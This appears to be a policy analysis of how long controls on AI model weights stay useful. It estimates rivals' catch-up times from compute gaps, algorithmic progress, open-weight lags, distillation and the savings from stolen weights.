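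The values of *a* cover the range of the main published estimates, and the likely value depends on the rival. For a rival using published methods and public data, *a* is about 2 to 6, and a hundredfold gap lasts 2.6 to 6.6 years if *k* is 1. For a rival that can train on a stronger model's outputs, *a* is nearer 10 or 15, and the gap lasts about two years or slightly less.

Estimates based on past models fall in the same range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, at which a hundredfold gap closes in just under five years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports a faster fall on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and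 reasoning. Among major developers, the compute used to train the smallest model that scored 15 per cent, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. At that rate the same gap closes in 2.4 years. Both figures measure how quickly the training requirement fell and don't show whether any rival trained a matching model.

### Which input matters most

The formula uses only the logarithm of the gap, so even large errors in the gap change T modestly. If the rival has twice as much compute as estimated, T falls by 0.6 years at a = 3 and by 0.3 years at a = 10. For a single rival, the uncertainty about a matters more, because raising a from 3 to 60 cuts T from 4.2 years to 1.1.

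When a government compares rivals, the gap between them can matter more. The developer with 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as many as a group with one eight-chip server. If the group's compute stays fixed, it needs 4.1 years to catch up at a = 10 and 8.6 years at a = 3.

Because a and k appear only as a product, growth in the rival's compute has the same effect as progress in methods. Compute growth matters most when methods improve slowly. Raising k from 1 to 2.5 shortens the useful life by 1.9 years at a = 3, but by only 0.2 years at a = 60.

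Export controls on chips can lower both B and k. A tenfold cut in the rival's compute makes a weight control last 2.1 years longer at a = 3 and one year longer at a = 10. The control would be permanent only if a × k were 1 or less, so freezing the rival's compute is not enough. At a = 3, the rival would have to lose at least two-thirds of its compute every year.

### What the formula leaves out

B is easy to overstate because experiments and failed runs also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the rival divides the time on its 1,000 chips in the same way, the final run gets a tenth of it and the gap becomes 1,000. T then rises to 6.3 years at a = 3, 3.0 years at a = 10 and 1.7 years at a = 60.

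Copying proven methods would let a developer skip some experiments, but perhaps not most of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

T is also only the time until the rival has enough compute to begin a final training run, which takes roughly three months. Adding those months to the figures for a gap of 1,000 gives 6.5, 3.3 and 1.9 years. The addition matters most at the fastest rates, and at a = 60 and a gap of 100, three months is more than a fifth of T.

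Skill is harder to quantify, but Mertens and colleagues give some idea of its scale. They compared models from the same developer, adjusting for release date and training compute, and found that those at the 90th percentile turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At a = 10, that difference equals 1.6 years of progress. Some of the spread comes from models that developers built for other purposes, so the 41-fold figure overstates the role of skill and luck. Even so, a rival whose first attempt goes badly could easily lose a year.

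The calculation can be irrelevant when a rival lacks the necessary data. If a capability depends on records that only one developer holds, cheaper compute does not help a rival reproduce it until the rival finds a substitute for those records.

The value of a may also depend on the size of the run. Cunningham and colleagues report rates from earlier scaling experiments of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, for pre-training alone. With a fixed budget, a hundredfold gap would last 11.4 years at the lower rate and 5.0 years at the higher. Both rates would apply to a rival moving from small runs to large ones, so using a single value of a can be misleading when the gap is very wide.

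Other omissions make T too long. The formula assumes that each rival trains its own model, but a rival may be able to download someone else's. Suppose a company with 1,000 chips catches up after two years and publishes its weights. Everyone who can run the model then has the capability, including the group with the eight-chip server, which would otherwise have waited 4.1 years. For the world as a whole, the control's useful life is therefore the shortest T among the developers willing to publish.

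Distillation can also give a rival a single large saving on top of the yearly fall. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. A fivefold saving would shorten T by about a year and a half at a = 3. Subtracting it at a = 10 or 15 would be double counting, because those rates already include distillation. The saving can be much larger for one narrow skill. After DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1, the models needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on science questions and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. A government that wants to guard one narrow skill should therefore expect a weight control to stay useful for less time than an average across many tests would suggest.

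### One change in efficiency, two effects

Pilz and colleagues describe the same process in terms of money. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget f_h(i), where f_h is hardware price performance. That budget produces a model with performance p, and how good the model is depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and algorithms improve each year, so a given level of performance takes less investment to reach (the access effect), and a given investment achieves higher performance (the performance effect). The formula for T measures only the access effect. It gives the time until the investment needed for a given level of performance falls to the rival's budget.

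The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms together cut the cost about 3.8-fold a year, so a rival with a hundredth of the money would have caught up in about three and a half years.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with three actors and an unspecified "Capability X" that appears once performance passes a threshold. The actors are a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget and an individual with a very small one. None of them can reach the threshold at first, but the large investor passes it at time 1, the company at time 2 and the individual at time 3. No one increases their spending, so the capability spreads only because efficiency improves.

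The large investor also benefits from that efficiency. In GovAI's version of the example, by the time the company has Capability X, the investor has reached a more dangerous Capability Y. A control that protected only the first model's weights would no longer keep Capability X from the company, but the investor would still be ahead.

### Keeping a rival below a level, or behind

A government might use weight controls to keep a rival below an absolute level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. In that case the useful life is T, which is finite whenever a × k is greater than 1. How far ahead the leader is by then matters only if it can use its better models for defence.

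A government might instead want to keep its own developers ahead. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's is

(C/B) × (g/k)^t

The rate of algorithmic progress, a, cancels out because both sides benefit from it equally. Faster progress shortens how long the control on each model stays useful, but it does not narrow the ratio between the two developers.

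If g equals k, the ratio stays at 100 and every new model has the same useful life. A rule that covered each new model would keep the rival T years behind indefinitely. With a = 10 and k = 2.5, T is 1.4 years. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year instead, the ratio would grow by a factor of 1.6 each year, and each year's new model would stay out of the rival's reach almost two months longer than the previous year's.

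This lead comes from compute. The weight control protects the lead by stopping rivals from copying the newest weights, which would let them catch up at once, at least until the next model. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the differences between the best models so far to compute, and the rest to shared progress, developers' own methods and features of particular models.

### The case for convergence

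A lead in compute may not remain a lead in performance. Pilz and colleagues point out that software could already read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Once a leader gets close to the maximum possible performance, further spending barely improves it and everyone else can catch up. Improvement may also stop being useful before that point, as when a voice-controlled device has to recognise only twenty commands and its model learns rare words.

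Language models have no such obvious ceiling, but they do have diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked out the consequences. Theirs is the working paper behind the January 2026 brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They compare a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. The two start with the same budget, and both benefit as algorithms improve 2.8-fold and hardware 1.4-fold a year. Loss follows

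L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is compute after allowing for better algorithms. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, so both developers approach the same floor. The leader gets near it sooner, and the gap between them first widens and then shrinks.

With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap is less than half its peak. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, taken from earlier research, the gap peaks after about ten years.

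Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is inconclusive. They found that the best models in a fixed price range had closed in on the best models overall. But when they used a model's size as a proxy for its training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The price comparison is weaker evidence about controls, because a cheap model may come from a developer with an enormous training budget.

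Two systems with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Very little text involves arithmetic, so being unable to add raises a system's average loss by almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from artificial data, because these systems are no longer approaching a fixed limit set by human writing. This is a serious weakness, since leading developers now spend heavily on that kind of training.

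*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by the same research group, narrows the claim. It proves that the leader and the follower converge on any measure with an upper limit, provided the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, they generally converge only if performance rises more slowly than log(log C), which itself rises by only about 7 per cent as C goes from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Most useful measures without a limit rise faster than this, so the leader keeps an advantage on them.

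A single trend can narrow the gap in test scores while widening the gap in the length of task that models can handle. The paper uses estimates of how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for a model to complete it half the time. It compares the frontier with a developer on a fixed budget, starting both from GPT-4 in March 2023. Under the paper's growth rates, the follower advances at 55 per cent of the leader's speed. On tasks that take a person one hour, the gap in success rates peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and is below three points after ten. By then, the leader's model can handle tasks of about 14,000 hours, and the follower's only about 70 hours. The numbers are a stylised extrapolation, but they show why the durability of a lead cannot be judged from a chart of test scores.

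### Rising investment and the rebound in spending

Leading AI developers are increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI separately reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in training budgets.

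Cheaper training may itself be one reason for the increase. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people sometimes use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and they call the extra use a rebound. After DeepSeek's efficient R1 model led many people to predict lower demand for chips, an essay from Epoch AI argued that the rebound in AI would be large. Better algorithms make a big training run more worthwhile because it yields a better model, which is the performance effect again. They also make AI cheaper relative to human labour, so customers buy more of it.

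The essay does not treat this as a law. Most studies of energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total consumption despite some rebound. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. As AI's price falls, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

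Both have happened in the history of computing. US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, as the price of computation fell. The share then declined even though computation kept getting cheaper, possibly because most customers already had the machines they wanted. In AI, spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending, but it is unclear how much of the rise it caused, because investors were also responding to better products and to one another.

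If AI does reach saturation, leaders will have less reason to outspend their rivals and g will fall. According to the essay, the opposite should happen if AI can replace workers across much of the economy, because firms could then move money from wages to compute. Wages are about 60 per cent of US output, and spending on computing hardware is about 0.6 per cent.

Leading developers cannot expand their compute faster than everyone else indefinitely, even with unlimited demand. A developer that held a tenth of the world's AI compute and expanded its share of the hardware fourfold a year, while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, would own all of it in a little over five years. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the top laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which makes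 further acceleration difficult.

### What decides between convergence and a lasting lead

The disagreement comes down mainly to how performance relates to compute and how fast each side's compute grows. If leader and rival gain equally from better algorithms, the possible outcomes are:

| Measure of performance | Both sides' compute grows at the same rate | The leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|
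| Has an upper limit, such as the share of fixed tasks completed | The gap eventually vanishes | The gap eventually vanishes, but usually later |
| Rises with the logarithm of compute | The gap stays the same | The gap grows steadily |
| Rises with a power of compute, such as the length of task a model can complete | The gap grows, but the ratio stays the same | The gap and the ratio both grow |

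Which row applies depends on what the government fears. If any model that can reliably write a working phishing campaign is dangerous, a measure with an upper limit is appropriate, and a leader's ability beyond that limit does not restore the control. If the government fears that a rival will find software flaws faster than defenders do, relative speed matters and there may be no upper limit. Even a tiny advantage can be decisive in direct competition. For example, a trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its competitors' may win most of the trades.

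The assumption of equal gains could also be wrong. Leaders can use their own models to speed up research and keep the results to themselves. If the leader's methods improved 12-fold a year and the rival's 10-fold, the effective gap would widen by a fifth each year even if neither side's chips changed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise on an index of model capability currently makes AI research about 9 per cent more productive. That figure would have to be about 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They consider the data poor but think the effect is growing, so the assumption of equal gains is less safe for the next few years than for the last few.

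The compute gap is clearly widening for rivals with fixed budgets. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026, with low confidence, that the gap with the large Chinese developers had not changed much over time. It thought this gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production. If so, a standing rule could protect a lead over those companies throughout that period, even though the control on each individual model would expire.

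## How long others have taken to match frontier models

In 2026 the best open-weight models matched closed models released two to eight months earlier. This delay, called the lag, is measured from a model's release to the release of another developer's model that matches it on a stated test. Estimates of the lag vary mainly because they use different tests. The shortest lags are hard to explain by cheaper training alone.

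### Two early cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published a model of the same size. They had adapted another group's published code, rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished training text from the description in the GPT-2 paper, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original that November. Because the method was public, withholding the weights delayed only people who lacked the skill or money to train a similar model themselves.

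GPT-3 took longer to spread. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and the South Korean company Naver announced a Korean-language model of similar size a year later. Outside researchers had to wait until May 2022, when Meta offered the weights of its OPT-175B to those who applied. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle to the spread of such models, followed by engineering skill. Guarding GPT-3's weights was therefore useful for a year at most against a large technology company, and for about two years against a researcher without a large cluster.

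### The current record

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurements. Raschka counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as a given open-weight model and the day that model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. These five selected releases are too few to establish a trend.

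A model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it matched a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so people who relied on open weights were 93 days behind.

This makes the lag at release a poor measure of how long a control lasts. Suppose open-weight developers publish a model every six months, and each one matches a closed model from three months before. The lag at release is then always three months. But if closed models reach a new capability just after the matched model comes out, open models don't match it until their next release, nine months later. On average, a new capability stays exclusive to closed models for six months, twice the lag at release.

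Epoch AI avoids this problem by calculating a lag for every day and averaging the results. The lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. For this figure, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and leniently counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When the open model had to have the higher central estimate, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

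Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, using the research organisation METR's estimates of the length of software tasks that models can handle. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch AI had already published nearly the same number from different data, so Mozilla's support for open models probably did not produce the result.

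The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gave a longer estimate, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and weighted five fields equally, so good results in one could not hide bad results in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language.

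*How far behind are open models?* also finds longer lags on private benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, it puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Its method lengthens the estimate because it gives a new open model a separate lag for every threshold it is the first open model to cross, including thresholds that closed models had crossed long before. A model can therefore count as ten months behind on one threshold while being much closer to the frontier overall. This method suits the study of controls because it measures how long each level of capability was out of reach.

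Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and their results differ by a factor of more than three. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), applied a look-back method like Raschka's to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science, mathematics and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

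| Source of the estimate | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
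| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6, which is four months older, scored 60 per cent.

The longer estimates are the better guide for judging a weight control, because a government wants to withhold what a model can do on new problems. Six to eight months is a reasonable figure for the first half of 2026. Later results for particular skills are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the models in all these studies, so the gap may have narrowed since.

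These figures apply to people who wait for someone else to publish weights. Rival frontier developers catch up much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed both two weeks later. A control on any one of these models would have kept very little from the other two companies. People with only a home computer wait longer than most. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

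### What a lag leaves out

Lags are measured from one model's release to another's, but a control on a model's weights starts being useful when the developer first trains the model. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag measured from release leaves out almost four months in which the model, or an early version of it, already existed. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI adds that leading developers do not always release their best ones. The developer of a matching open-weight model also has that model for a while before publishing it, which shortens the control's useful life against that developer but not against people who have to wait for the release.

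Tuning to benchmarks makes lags look shorter than they are. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If they are right, the practical gap shrank between early 2025 and mid-2026, even though the benchmark gap measured by Epoch AI grew slightly.

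A model can also be close to the frontier on average but far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the best closed models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, for none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. Two of the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months could not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps. It also warned against applying its results to other fields, so a government worried about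 pathogens would need a lag measured on biological tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI also tested reliability on long tasks by having models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of ten. A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can retry. At one in ten, ten independent attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success rates against a well-guarded company would be lower.

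A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for this task, however far it is behind the frontier.

### Working backwards from the lags

The formula for useful life can also show what a given lag implies about efficiency. Rearranged, it becomes

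a × k = (C/B)^(1/T)

where C/B is the compute gap at the start, T is the time in years, a is the yearly fall in the compute needed and k is the yearly growth in the rival's compute. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute caught up in six months, a × k would be 10², or 100. Even if the rival's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed would have to fall 40-fold a year. The evidence on rivals that can train on a stronger model's outputs points to 10-fold or 15-fold. Only the doubtful 60-fold estimate from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* would be enough.

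When estimates of both models' training compute exist, they can replace C and B, and k is no longer needed because the follower's compute is already known. The estimates for the following pairs come from Epoch AI, and the one for o1 is rougher than the others.

| Follower | Closed model it matched | Compute ratio | Time between releases | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
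| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 7 | 8.5 months | 15-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 10 | 130 days | 640-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 3 months | 4,000-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 | 86 | 6.6 months | 3,000-fold |

The match in the top row comes from CAISI's tests, the one for o1 from Raschka's index, and the other two from Epoch AI's index. The compute figures for GPT-5, o1 and Grok 4 are speculative, but no plausible correction would give all four rows similar rates. The larger rates cannot be yearly trends, because if the compute needed fell 3,000-fold every year, a training run the size of Grok 4's would, within two years, take one eight-chip server only a few hours.

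Some of these cases have particular causes. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so Kimi K2.5 may have matched a model that other leading developers could also have trained with far less compute. DeepSeek-R1 appeared when several companies were learning to train models to reason at length, which saved much more compute than most new methods do. This was a single jump, but it becomes an enormous annual rate when measured over a short interval. The top row uses the longest interval and tests that DeepSeek did not choose. Its annual rate is 15-fold, at the upper end of the range for a rival that can distil.

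Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold compute gap may also be too high. It comes from company budgets (in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined), and final training runs can be closer together than budgets. If the gap were fivefold, a rival would close it in six months, given a 10-fold yearly fall in the compute needed and 2.5-fold yearly growth in the rival's compute. Llama 3.1 405B's lag of 71 days is no evidence that a developer with little compute can catch up that fast, because Meta used about 11 times as many chip-hours to train it as DeepSeek used for V3.

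Time before release could account for much of the rest. If the leader's model had existed for four months before its release, as o3 apparently did, then a six-month lag would really be ten months. Closing a tenfold gap in ten months requires a 16-fold yearly gain, part of which would come from growth in the rival's compute. Any delay in releasing the rival's model would raise the required rate again.

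### How much distillation explains

A rival that trains on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation, does not have to rediscover everything the leader learned. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data it obtained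 this way.

Those quantities are evidence that distillation took place, but they do not measure how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without it. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation to American negotiators in July as a standard technique. The officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

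Reuters' sources also disagreed about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. A US official familiar with the July talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the US official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

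Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show how distillation works in practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

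The amount of data involved makes it plausible that distillation has a substantial effect. Epoch AI notes that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a model trained on another model's outputs can be much less capable than the original. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the version with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent on a PhD-level science exam, against R1's 72 per cent, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also usually takes large-scale training by trial and error, which a rival has to run on its own chips.

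Z.ai's recent progress fits either explanation. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work, having built such models for longer than almost anyone. But a developer would also use another model's outputs during post-training, so the company's statement doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from them. Skill clearly matters as well as compute. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but its open-weight model was almost three times as far behind at release as Moonshot's.

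A rough calculation suggests that the US official and the two people who disagreed could all be right. If distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of three to five, in line with Epoch AI's low-confidence guess, a gap of 2 to 3.3 times remains. If the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, closing the rest in six months requires methods that cut the compute requirement by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4 a year, which is roughly what published methods and public data provide. On the logarithmic scale used in the formula, distillation would account for 50 to 70 per cent of the catch-up. That would make it the largest single cause, but Chinese engineers would still have a great deal to do.

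A better test would be what happens when access gets harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese lags should lengthen, and more on private tests than on public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two months after the advisory with the shortest lag of Raschka's five. This is weak evidence against his argument, since Moonshot could have collected its data much earlier.

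Almost all the lags above come from closed models whose developers sold access to them, so they measure how long guarding weights is useful when anyone can buy the outputs. Without distillation, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 10 to 17 months to catch up, if each year its compute grew 2.5-fold and the compute needed fell twofold to sixfold. A developer could try to gain that longer period by keeping a model entirely to itself, but this would work only until a competitor began selling access to a comparable model. In February 2026, that took no more than two weeks.

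## What a copy of the weights gives that retraining does not

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities on the day of the theft, while a rival who trains an equivalent model gets them later, has to pay for the training and may fail. According to premise 4 of the argument that controls expire, the two end up equally well served. How accurate this is depends largely on how many chips each has, because copying the weights saves the cost of training the model but not the cost of running it.

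### What three thieves would save

Suppose a developer has just trained a model on 100,000 chips for $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost, and three parties steal the weights on the same day. A state has 10,000 similar chips, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. A firm has 1,000 chips and a criminal group has one eight-chip server, and neither can afford more. Without the theft, each would have to wait until it could train an equivalent model with published methods and public data. Improvements in these reduce the compute needed by a factor of two to six each year.

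| | State (10,000 chips) | Firm (1,000 chips) | Group (8 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until it could retrain | 10–17 months | 2.6–6.6 years | 5.3–13.6 years |
| Cost of the final training run by then | $110–180 million | $5 million | $40,000 |
| Copies its own chips could run | About 400 | About 40 | None |

The last row assumes a model the size of Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 20 chips, which means three eight-chip servers.

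The state, the firm and the group each save less than $490 million, because each would have waited until the training run fitted its budget. The state saves the most. Developers often spend at least three times as much compute on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run, so the state's full saving could exceed $400 million, unless it would have done those experiments anyway for its own models. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study of weight security, puts the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, before counting talent and infrastructure. His estimate is the price of having an equivalent model immediately, which the firm and the group could never have paid.

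The long waits in the table also overstate how much time a copy saves the smaller parties, because they can download an equivalent model once somebody else publishes one. In the first half of 2026, equivalents appeared about six to eight months after a closed model's release. A copy therefore saves all three parties roughly that long, plus any time the developer kept the model private before release. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. On the recent record, that is too pessimistic for general ability, but it could be right for a skill that open-weight developers cannot match or choose not to publish.

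The savings in data and skill are largest for the firm. The copy already contains whatever the model learned from data that outsiders cannot download, such as the simulated tasks that leading developers spend heavily on. A state could commission similar data, but a firm with 1,000 chips probably could not. The firm also avoids the risk of a bad training run, which could set it back a year. It would still need engineers who can run a large model across many chips. RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Nevo cautions that this does not always work completely, but considers such obstacles small compared with producing the weights. These obstacles are bigger for the criminal group, which may have nobody who has run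 a model of this size.

A copy has some uses that no retrained equivalent has. Attackers can use it to study an adversary's exact system unobserved, and a rival developer can train its own next model on the copy's outputs, a method called distillation. Distillation through a paid service depends on accounts that the original developer can close, but the holder of a copy can generate as many training examples as its chips allow. The state, which has enough chips both to run the copy and to train the new model, would gain most from this.

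### Why running costs decide how much a thief can do

The criminal group could rent the hardware it lacks. Three servers would cost about $35,000 a month at about $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, and it is thousands of times less than the cost of the original training run. Stealing the weights therefore removes nearly all of the cost of an attack that needs only one copy working for a few weeks.

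For a thief who wants to use the model widely, running it can cost more than training it did. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, running costs would equal the $490 million training cost after 98 trillion tokens. A group that used 10 million tokens a day would spend $50 a day and never come close to that total. A service with 10 million users would reach it once each user had consumed about 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the forecast in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running costs will dominate at that scale.

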